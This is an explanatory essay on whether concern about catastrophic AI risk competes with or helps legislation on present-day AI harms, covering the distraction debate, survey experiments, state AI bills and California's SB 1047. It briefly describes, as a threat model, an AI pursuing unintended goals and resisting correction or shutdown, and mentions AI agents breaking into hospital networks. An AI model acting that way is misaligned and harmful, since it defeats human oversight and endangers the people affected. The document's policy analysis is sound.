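# Present-Day AI Harms and Catastrophic Risk in Legislative Politics

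## Two kinds of concern about AI and how they could compete or help each other

Some people want laws on artificial intelligence (AI) to address present-day harms, meaning injuries that AI systems already cause. Others want laws to address catastrophic risk, the chance that advanced systems contribute to mass death or very large damage. Both groups turn to the same legislatures. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), citing a legislative tracker, reports that American state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150. Since at least 2016, critics have claimed that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from present-day harms. According to this claim, known as the distraction hypothesis, the two concerns compete. They could also help each other if work on one brings votes, allies or legal precedents to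 the other.

### What the two terms cover

Plaintiffs in several American lawsuits allege that conversations with chatbots contributed to teenagers' suicides and self-harm. Biased decisions are another present-day harm. Crawford and Calo (2016), in *Nature*, cited an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into software that judges widely used to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. The software was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag black defendants as white ones.

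*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two main routes to catastrophe. Malicious people might use AI to make weapons they could not have made alone; in 2022 researchers showed that a system built to design medicines could instead generate thousands of candidate chemical weapons. Or a very capable system might pursue a goal its makers never intended and resist when they try to correct it or switch it off. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that concerns human extinction or a permanent loss of control. California's 2025 law SB 53 sets a lower threshold, defining a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage.

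The line between the two kinds of concern is less clear than these definitions suggest. Suppose that an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions, breaks into a hospital's network. If the hospital has to turn patients away, that is a present-day harm. If the agent does the same to two hundred hospitals, the damage may well pass California's threshold. The agent has the same ability in both cases, and perhaps the same safeguard would have stopped it. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 were real intrusions and also evidence of what a larger one might look like. Curl and Rozenshtein sort AI harms into six classes and put both mass-produced phishing emails and help with biological weapons under security threats.

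### The quarrel

Crawford and Calo complained in 2016 that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from systems already used in hospitals and courtrooms, whose effects nobody had an agreed way to assess. One example was a program that predicted which patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It did well in most situations, but it recommended sending asthma patients home, although asthma puts them at high risk. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared among the people who needed further care in the records the program learned from. Finding such an error requires studying the hospital's rules as well as the software, and Crawford and Calo wanted funders to pay for more of this work. Their complaint was about research, and they did not claim that any legislature had neglected a law.

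The quarrel became public in March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation, and also whether it should let machines flood the media with propaganda and automate away fulfilling jobs. Their demands included watermarks for synthetic media and liability for harm caused by AI.

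Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell answered the letter within days, in a statement from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023). They agreed with its demand for watermarks, which they had also made in 2021, but thought that fearmongering overshadowed it. They said the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, including the exploitation of workers, the taking of data and the concentration of power in a few hands. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's complaint seems more exact. In a reply that IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted at the time, they accepted that misinformation, labour and safety were among the main risks, but objected that in each case the letter presented a speculative version of a problem that was already hurting people.

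The two sides differed less in their demands than in their rhetoric, and the demands matter more for lawmaking. Both wanted ways to tell synthetic media from real media. The letter's signatories wanted liability for harm caused by AI, while Gebru and her co-authors wanted builders to be accountable for their products' outputs. A legislator could have written a bill based on these shared demands without deciding who was right about superintelligence.

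That was less true of the statement of 30 May 2023, which contained no proposal. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most cited scientists. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, put the total at more than 350 signatories. The press release called it crucial to address the harms people already felt, but the statement mentioned no present-day harm. A reply the next day, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), asked why the company executives who signed had not shut down their data centres if they believed that current systems or their immediate successors might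 kill everyone.

In June the editors of *Nature* sided with the critics, calling narratives about existential risk "fearmongering". According to Swoboda and colleagues' summary, the editors argued that such narratives do damage by feeding a race between nations that benefits technology companies and weakens the case for regulation, and by letting a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, replied that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before one may ignore it, and that *Nature* had nothing like the expertise needed to dismiss this one. This is a good argument for taking catastrophic risk seriously, but it does little to settle whether doing so takes resources away from other problems. Price grants that time and money are finite, and recommends a joined-up approach.

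Bender and Alex Hanna applied the distraction claim most directly to lawmaking in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, first published in August 2023. As existing harms, they listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software and discrimination in housing and health care. They argued that corporate laboratories misdirect regulators by producing poor research about imaginary scenarios. As evidence, they cited the voluntary promises AI executives had made to President Biden that summer, which they considered toothless. Over seven years, the group said to be distracted had thus changed from researchers to the public and then to regulators, and evidence about one group need not tell us much about the others.

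Swoboda and colleagues later split the hypothesis into four claimed effects of talk about existential risk: more hype and investment, executives dominating policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians writing proposals about future AI instead of present harms. They found little support for any of the four. Against the claim about politicians, they noted that in 2024 Gavin Newsom, California's governor, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and that Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the verdict should be read with some care. A more serious limit is that these examples show that present-day harms received attention, but not how much they would have received if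 nobody had talked about extinction. The paper does accept that there are some trade-offs, since a person worried about bias may want rules for cleaning training data that a person worried about loss of control thinks useless.

### Attempts at reconciliation

In 2019, before the dispute became so heated, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh described two seemingly separate communities, one working on immediate challenges and the other on longer-term ones. They argued for bridging the gap, partly because of path dependence, in which decisions made now may narrow the choices open to people later.

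Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, doubted that concerns about AI were being divided in the right place. They argued that people who speak of near-term and long-term issues conflate four questions: how advanced the AI systems are, how far in the future their effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme. A system in use today can have distant effects, as when a lending or policing algorithm might entrench inequality for generations. They also gave an example of the confusion that results. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. But as two other researchers pointed out in reply, Bostrom's argument never assumed that it was coming soon. The two men actually disagreed about how important and how feasible it was to work on the problem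 now.

Joint policy would take more than a clearer vocabulary. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed using an "incompletely theorized agreement", a concept from constitutional law in which people agree on what to do while still disagreeing about why. This approach suits cases where the disagreement looks intractable and the need for action is urgent. They also warned that if experts fight over policymakers' attention as if it were fixed in supply, policymakers may come to see them as just more interest groups.

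Stix and Maas's historical evidence is mixed. They blame public feuding for a missed chance to shape nanotechnology policy in the early 2000s, and credit cooperation for the shared standards on recombinant DNA that scientists set at Asilomar in 1975 and for the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. But by their own account, the scientists who opposed missile defences had a high level of consensus on concrete goals. That case suggests that consensus is useful, but it provides little evidence about whether people who disagree about the nature of the danger can reach one. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which they also cite, is a better precedent.

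Atoosa Kasirzadeh went further and questioned whether the two kinds of danger are separate. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts the usual picture, a sudden and decisive event brought about by superintelligent AI, with an accumulative one, in which smaller social and ethical harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. If the accumulative picture is right, laws against disinformation or surveillance also help guard against catastrophe. But nobody has yet been able to test whether smaller harms do lead to catastrophe in this way. The idea also fits badly with statutes like SB 53, which defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident, so damage that builds up over years from thousands of small harms would not meet the definition.

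In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (*TIME*, August 2023), Brauner and Chan argued that work on current problems could help prevent extinction threats. That October, the Future of Life Institute joined the advocacy group Encode Justice in an open letter asking for three US policies to address both current and future harms.

### Where the concerns meet in a legislature

"Attention" is too vague to look for in a legislative record. It helps to separate five things that the two concerns could compete over or help each other with, and to decide in advance what would count as competition or help.

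| | Competition | Help |
|---|---|---|
| Public concern | People who hear about one danger worry less about the other | Worry about one danger raises worry about the other, or support for laws against it |
| Agenda time | Lawmakers drop or delay a bill on one concern to deal with the other | A scandal, hearing or bill on one concern wins time for the other |
| Text of a bill | Sponsors give up provisions on one concern to pass those on the other | One provision serves both, or a bill passes because it contains both |
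| Allies | Groups fight each other's bills, or spend money and favours against each other | Groups with different reasons support the same bill, or resist the same threat |
| Legal tools | A rule made for one concern closes off a remedy for the other | A duty, remedy or court ruling won for one concern is usable for the other |

Often the two concerns will neither compete nor help each other. Two bills can pass in the same session without affecting each other, so passage in the same session doesn't show that one helped the other. An amendment that trades one provision for another is much better evidence of a connection, as is a sponsor's explanation of why a clause was removed.

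**Public concern** is the easiest of the five to measure, and Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi measure it directly in survey experiments. It is also the furthest removed from legislation, since voters may worry about both dangers without legislators passing a law on either.

Some legislatures have less agenda time than others. A state legislature that passes dozens of AI bills can probably find room for one more, although each bill still needs a committee hearing and the governor's signature. Congress is slower. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* reported in 2024 on a bipartisan road map for AI legislation published by Charles Schumer, the Senate majority leader. The road map and its supporting material mentioned existential risk once. Four other senators had proposed federal oversight of frontier models, the most capable general AI models, but one of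 them, Mitt Romney, thought a law that year unlikely because "we move as slow as molasses". Catastrophic risk seems unlikely to have crowded much out of that agenda. Showing that it did would require identifying a bill on present-day harms that was otherwise ready to move.

The wording of a bill determines who must comply with it, and wording that suits concerns about catastrophic risk can miss present-day harms, or the reverse. Legislators often define a frontier model by the computation used to train it, for example more than 10^26 operations. A bill limited to such models may not cover a small company whose companion app harms a teenager. If a bill instead regulates products on sale to the public, it may miss a dangerous model that a laboratory still keeps for its own use.

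In the United States, a federal bill may also determine which state laws survive. Federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can expressly bar states from legislating on a subject. Both are forms of preemption. A savings clause exempts named kinds of state law, such as child-safety laws. Together, preemption and savings clauses allow trades that would otherwise be hard to arrange. Congress could adopt federal rules on catastrophic risk in return for preempting state laws on biased decisions, or it could preserve state child-safety laws while preempting state laws on catastrophic risk.

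Paul Sabatier proposed in the late 1980s that policy changes through advocacy coalitions: legislators, officials, researchers and campaigners who share basic beliefs about a problem and coordinate their efforts, commonly over a decade or more. He argued that members compromise readily on details, such as the choice of a penalty, but hardly ever on their core beliefs. An alliance between parents who have lost a child and researchers who fear extinction does not fit this description well. It is closer to a looser kind of coalition, in which groups coordinate over time whatever their reasons. Sabatier's theory suggests that such an alliance would break up when its members' aims diverge, whereas Stix and Maas think that agreement on practical steps can be enough. One joint letter is too little evidence to decide between these views. Stronger evidence would be the same groups still working together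 after a bargain that gave something to only one of them.

Much of the dispute over AI is about who may sue whom, and for what. A family who believe that a chatbot drove their son to harm himself, for example, could sue for negligence. They would have to show that the company owed him a duty of care, meaning a duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, that it failed to meet this duty, and that the failure caused the injury. They could also rely on product liability, which makes a maker or seller responsible for injury caused by a defective product, whether the defect is in the design or is a missing warning. Product liability is often strict, in which case the family would not have to prove carelessness. They would still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, and they might first have to persuade a court that a chatbot is a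 product.

Legislatures can add to these routes or block them. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required developers of high-risk systems to use "reasonable care" against algorithmic discrimination, a phrase taken from negligence law. Victims can enforce a statute themselves only if it gives them a private right of action; otherwise, enforcement is up to officials such as a state's attorney general. Illinois gives people this right when their biometric data is misused, and Curl and Rozenshtein report a $50 million settlement by the facial-recognition company Clearview AI in a case brought partly under that law. A safe harbour instead protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions, such as following an approved safety plan.

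A court ruling or statute that addresses one concern can also affect the other. If a court holds in a self-harm case that a chatbot is a product, the victims of a later cyberattack by an AI agent may be able to use the ruling. If a legislature drafts a broad safe harbour for companies that follow a plan against biological weapons, it may defeat a family's claim in a self-harm case.

People with these two concerns may not want the same policies, however. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that liability both compensates victims and deters companies, but that preventive rules are more valuable when a harm is hard to reverse. A catastrophe is close to the extreme case of such a harm, so someone chiefly worried about catastrophe may care more about testing or licensing than about the right to sue. Companies can make use of this difference. In 2024 IBM's head of government affairs, Chris Padilla, told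 reporters that the government should hold developers and users of AI liable through the courts for the harms they cause. He offered this as an alternative to licensing.

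## Experiments and surveys on whether catastrophic risk distracts from present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed people warnings about extinction and then asked how much they worried about AI's immediate harms. Across three studies with 10,800 people, they found no consistent sign of distraction, although one result did suggest it.

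### The headline experiments

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in online studies. They balanced each sample for gender and political ideology. Study 1, on 1 February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Study 3, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one study. The researchers preregistered the studies, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

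In each study, one group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short opening text under it. A second group read five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

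Participants then rated various outcomes. In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi measured what they called capability by asking how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a given problem. They later thought this question might mix up the probability of a harm with its size, so in Study 2 they asked about likelihood (will this happen within ten years?) and impact (how significant would it be if it did?). In Study 3, they used all three measures and had every participant rate every statement, rather than only one for each kind of outcome as in the first two studies.

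The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate risks, ratings of those risks should have fallen. The table shows the headlines' effect on those ratings.

| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
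|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests a few will look significant by luck. Six of the seven estimates are positive, but only the first is clearly distinguishable from zero after the adjustment.

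In Study 2, people who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less if they happened. This fall of 0.42 is roughly what the distraction hypothesis predicts. Its adjusted p-value just misses the customary cut-off of 0.05, but that alone would be a poor reason to dismiss it. Study 3 provides a better reason, because it had more participants and its estimate was slightly positive. Its published coefficient and unadjusted p-value of 0.45 imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 looks unlikely, though a small one remains possible. It is not clear why the two studies differ, but it may be partly because half the participants in Study 2 were British, or because the number of statements each person rated changed.

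The impact measure may also be too blunt to be much evidence for or against distraction. In Study 3, people rated existential risks well below immediate ones for capability and likelihood, but about the same for impact. It would be strange to believe that a threat to humanity's survival and a rise in misinformation are equally significant, so participants may have given a high rating to anything that sounded important.

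The article's title is therefore slightly stronger than its evidence. In a University of Zurich press release about the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

### From an online panel to a legislature

The experiments are evidence against one way distraction might work, in which voters hear warnings about extinction and stop caring about biased decisions or lost jobs, and legislators then feel less pressure to act on either. If a few headlines had a large effect of this kind, studies of this size would probably have found it more than once. But five headlines take only a few minutes to read, so the studies don't show what months of news coverage would do.

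The rating scale also let people give both misinformation and extinction nine out of ten, whereas a committee chair with time for only one hearing has to choose between them. The experiment left out competition for news coverage as well, because the researchers decided which headlines each group would see. In a real newspaper, a story about extinction may take the place of one about wrongful arrests, leaving readers less aware of the arrests.

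Bender and Hanna's complaint was about regulators. Officials might neglect present-day harms because of the experts they consult or the research they commission, even if the public's concerns stay the same. Hoes and Gilardi also asked questions closer to politics, including whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI development and, in Study 2, whether they supported AI policies. But their published conclusion about distraction is based on the three ratings.

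### The Distraction Argument and the record of institutions

Evidence about institutions has to come from argument and history rather than experiments. Swoboda and colleagues set out what they call the Distraction Argument in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has the four effects already described, on investment, executives, companies and politicians. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject at least one premise.

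For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would take attention away from current harms. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the alarm, and some of the money could have gone towards fixing current problems. Executives are prominent in AI policy, but tobacco and energy executives have also long been prominent in policy on their industries, and they usually played risks down.

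They are less convincing on whether companies steer discussion towards the future. They cite Google's decision in February 2024 to take a Gemini feature offline after it produced biased and historically inaccurate images of people. That does suggest that companies worry about present embarrassments. They also cite whistleblowers' allegations that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks, and infer that the company wanted to suppress talk of all harms. But a company could silence its employees about today's products while its executives gave speeches about superintelligence.

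Swoboda and colleagues judge the argument "largely unsupported", but they allow that companies could cause some distraction if they spoke only about systems that do not exist yet and explicitly played down current harms. They also doubt the second premise, since attention to one risk of a technology may draw attention to its others. They base this doubt partly on a review by Grunewald, written at the height of the dispute in 2023. He found that interest in AI ethics, as measured by Google searches, had grown or held steady, and that organisations working on it were still receiving grants. The review was a sensible early check, but it covered only the first months after the extinction statement. Searches and grants may also have grown less than they would have without the attention to catastrophic risk.

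Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues make the opposing case in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024). Most of them worked at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They reviewed 167 papers and sorted the risks and harms they found into 14 categories, from discrimination and privacy violations to the exploitation of workers and environmental damage. They see a "visibility gap" between this literature and the most prominent international initiatives, such as Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, which they say prioritized speculative catastrophes and technical safety.

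Their review shows that researchers had written a great deal about present-day harms, but it did not include a comparable count of what governments discussed, so it is good evidence for only one side of the gap. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues also suggest other reasons why officials might overlook these harms. Some harms are hard to see, such as poor working conditions far down the supply chain for labelled data, and enough evidence may take years to emerge. They also blame private interests and geopolitical priorities. Any of these could keep a harm off the agenda even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

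The two papers agree on the facts of the 2023 summit. Swoboda and colleagues accept that it emphasised existential risk but consider this normal for an international meeting, just as climate summits prioritise global warming over habitat loss. This is a reasonable defence of the summit, but it would be weaker if the same priorities had carried over into the AI Safety Institute, which Britain had created as a permanent public body with staff and a budget.

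In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would prioritise serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, along with crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues could fairly cite the exclusion of bias as an example of what they had feared. But fraud and child abuse images are also documented harms, and the institute was to have a new team on criminal misuse. The government was separating security from fairness, and there were present-day harms in both categories.

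Events in the United States make it even harder to blame worry about catastrophic risk for keeping bias off the agenda. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff note in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They also quote Vice President Vance, who told the 2025 AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. If worry about catastrophe had been the obstacle, one would expect bias to gain ground once that worry went out of favour, but neither government's announcements gave bias more attention. In 2025 both concerns seem to have been losing ground to economic growth.

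### What state legislators thought and did

Jacobson and colleagues provide some rare evidence about legislators. In December 2021 they emailed 7,355 American state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states answered their survey. Asked to choose between two views, 73 per cent said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern that innovators should take more seriously. The rest chose the view that the benefits for innovation were tremendous and the risks not too hard to address. Democrats and Republicans answered similarly, with 76 and 70 per cent choosing the first view. Of all respondents, 65 per cent thought it better to start regulating at once than to wait.

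Only about 2 per cent of those invited replied, and people who answer a survey about AI policy are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. Republicans made up 65 per cent of the sample, compared with 54 per cent of all state legislators. The reported results include no question comparing present-day harms with catastrophic risk, so the survey does not test for distraction. It is more useful as a baseline, because most of these legislators already said they were worried about harms to society a year before ChatGPT and well before the extinction statement.

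That shared worry did not always lead to strong laws. Jacobson and colleagues also studied the passage of four laws between 2019 and 2022, and the clearest case is Idaho's law on software that estimates whether a defendant can safely go free before trial. ProPublica had investigated similar software. The original bill required proof that such tools were free of bias. Mark Manweiler, speaking for the state's criminal defence lawyers, opposed it, arguing that bias in algorithms was "a theoretical potential problem", while the existing bail system was already unfair to people without money. The sponsor, a Republican, shifted his argument from fairness to transparency. The legislature removed the bias requirement and unanimously passed the rest, which opened the tools to public inspection.

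Manweiler's objection has the same form as the distraction hypothesis, since he wanted lawmakers to deal with a real harm before a speculative one. But the harm he considered speculative was algorithmic bias, which critics of the extinction statement consider real. Whether people consider a harm speculative depends partly on what they compare it with.

The Idaho bill also had an unlikely backer in the American Bail Coalition, a trade association for companies that insure bail bonds. These companies had money at stake because courts that release more defendants on the advice of software need fewer bonds. Jeff Clayton, the coalition's director, helped to draft and amend the bill. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union told the committee about a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions, which interested some previously sceptical legislators. Groups with quite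 different reasons thus helped the same bill, although this meant giving up its provision on bias.

In Illinois, members of both parties voted in 2019 to make employers notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment requiring certain employers to report the race of applicants and of the people they hired. Colorado's 2021 law on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote. Colorado's 2022 law restricting facial recognition won some Republican support. Six academics had testified or submitted statements in favour, and the companies and agencies that used the technology were divided.

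Jacobson and colleagues infer that the parties can agree on AI as long as the problem is vague and the remedy is mild, and that agreement tends to fail once a bill touches an old dispute such as racial equity. They studied only bills that became law, so they can't say how often these disputes stopped a bill from passing. Still, in the debates they recount, the obstacles to rules on bias were partisanship, burdens on business and doubts about whether the rules were workable. Discrimination laws were hard to pass before catastrophic risk became a prominent cause. Anyone who blames the distraction effect for a weak bias law in 2024 or 2025 has to show that it did more to weaken the law than these older obstacles did.

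### Which messages move people

Some people who worry about catastrophe now think they should talk about it less. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which also surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. The others work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All four want the public to demand stronger laws on AI, including laws against catastrophic risk, so the work is best read as campaigners' research.

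This doesn't contradict Hoes and Gilardi, because reading about extinction may convince people that AI is more dangerous without making them willing to act. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, various polls find that about 60 per cent of people are concerned about losing control of AI. Yet respondents to the Seismic Foundation's survey ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. If AI matters so little to voters, talk of extinction has not drawn much public attention away from present-day harms.

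Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why warnings about extinction fail. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The first reason seems doubtful given their own data. They report that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots, and those stories are also about death. The third reason fits better, since most parents can imagine losing a child. It also fits an apparent counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that they agree affected public opinion. They point out that many viewers remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

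FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises communicators to move away from narratives of inevitable harm and to explain how people can design AI to reduce bias. This suggests that not everyone who studies framing would advise campaigners to tell the most upsetting true story they can find. However, the guidance aims to improve public understanding, which may call for different messages from those that get people to act.

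In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach and colleagues expect public pressure over jobs and children to create demand for "structural measures" against AI risks in general. This is the paper's important claim for lawmaking, but the message test could not check it. If it is right, the distraction hypothesis would be reversed, because attention to present-day harms would also help those who fear catastrophe. But this could easily fail, since parents who want chatbots kept away from children may be satisfied with an age limit, which does nothing about catastrophic risk.

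Whether such people could agree on a broader law depends partly on why they disagree. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast and compared those of optimists and pessimists. Opposing conclusions contradicted each other in 82 per cent of pairs about existential risk, 37 per cent about jobs and 26 per cent about human relationships. Disputes about extinction and jobs came mainly from different forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect, while values and definitions played a larger part in disputes about AI companions. For example, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a companion-app company, cited reductions in loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute these reductions but questioned whether comfort from an artificial partner was the kind of good that mattered.

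Although this evidence comes from podcast guests rather than legislators, the difference between these disagreements matters for coalitions. New evidence, such as a serious accident, might change minds about catastrophe or jobs, but would do less to settle what counts as friendship. A law on chatbots that encourage self-harm doesn't have to settle that question, because people on both sides of the companionship debate already agree that a child's suicide is a harm.

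## California's SB 1047, the vetoed catastrophic-risk bill of 2024

In September 2024, Governor Newsom had a few weeks to decide on bills about both present-day AI harms and catastrophic risk. The law firm Pillsbury (2024) counted 38 AI bills that the legislature sent him as its session ended. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the catastrophic-risk bill written by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco.

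### What the final bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to developers of "covered models", which were models trained with more than 10^26 operations using computing power that cost over $100 million. A company that further trained an existing covered model also counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent over $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the operation thresholds but not the dollar amounts.

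No model known at the time was this large, so the bill would not have applied to the chatbots people were then using. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) reported that the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of the computing power the bill specified.

Developers had to guard against "critical harm", which meant any of the following:

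- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same amount of harm from a model that acts with little human supervision and does something that would be a crime if a person did it
- other harms to public safety of comparable severity

The model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it, and harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. The bill did not define "mass casualties," but a teenager's suicide or a biased hiring decision would have fallen far short of any plausible definition.

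Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, and be able to shut down the training and every copy the developer controlled. The bill also required the developer to write a safety and security protocol setting out how it would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown. The developer would have had to put senior staff in charge of following the protocol, publish a redacted copy, and show the state's Attorney General the full text on request.

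Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and add safeguards. The bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, the developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have had to send the Attorney General an annual statement of compliance and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

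Most of these duties required "reasonable care". A court judging whether a developer had taken it would consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The bill called these considerations "relevant but not conclusive", so it offered no safe harbour, and a developer could follow its own protocol and still lose in court.

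Only the Attorney General and employees punished for whistleblowing could sue under the bill. The maximum fine was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 per cent for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million in computing power, the maximum fine for a first violation would be $10 million, only 2 per cent of the $500 million in damage that the bill treated as critical. Developers therefore probably had more to fear from the damages, including punitive damages, that the Attorney General could also seek.

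### How the liability provisions changed

Wiener told the Assembly committee that technologists had pressed him to include strict liability, government licences and a private right of action. He rejected all three, according to CalMatters' transcript of the 18 June hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). The bill itself changed between March and September. The table compares the final text with the March version, as staff described it in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), and with the version that the Assembly committee proposed in June.

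| | March | June | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement to the state | Certificate under penalty of perjury | Certificate under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, no mention of perjury |
| Starting to train a model | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk remained | No such ban | No such ban |
| Court orders | Only after harm or an imminent threat | Only after harm or an imminent threat | No such condition |
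| Maximum fine | 10%, then 30%, of development cost excluding labour | The same | 10%, then 30%, of computing cost, and only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Outside audits | "As appropriate" | Required from 2028 | Required every year from 2026 |

Under the March text, developers would have had to determine, before training a model, whether they could rule out dangerous capabilities and, if so, certify this under penalty of perjury. The California Chamber of Commerce, which led a coalition of trade associations against the bill, objected to the threat of criminal liability. The June amendments removed the pre-training determination but kept perjury for later certificates of compliance. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists later versions dated 3 July, 19 August and 22 August, so legislators probably dropped the perjury clause in one of them.

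The changes ruled out some, but not all, suits brought before any harm occurred. Both committees' summaries limited court orders and damages to cases of actual harm or imminent threat, but did not limit fines this way. The final text reversed this. If the Attorney General found a company training a covered model without a safety protocol, the state could ask a judge to order it to write one, but could not fine it unless someone had suffered harm or the public was in imminent danger.

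Even so, the bill was somewhat broader than Wiener made it sound. He told the committee that the Attorney General could sue only after a catastrophe, and only if the company had not done its safety evaluation. But the final text allowed a fine if a violation caused a single death or damage to property. When Joe Patterson, the committee's Republican vice-chair, asked whether the bill would stop other lawsuits, Wiener said it would not, and the final text did preserve every existing remedy. However, it would not have given families a new right to sue over a chatbot.

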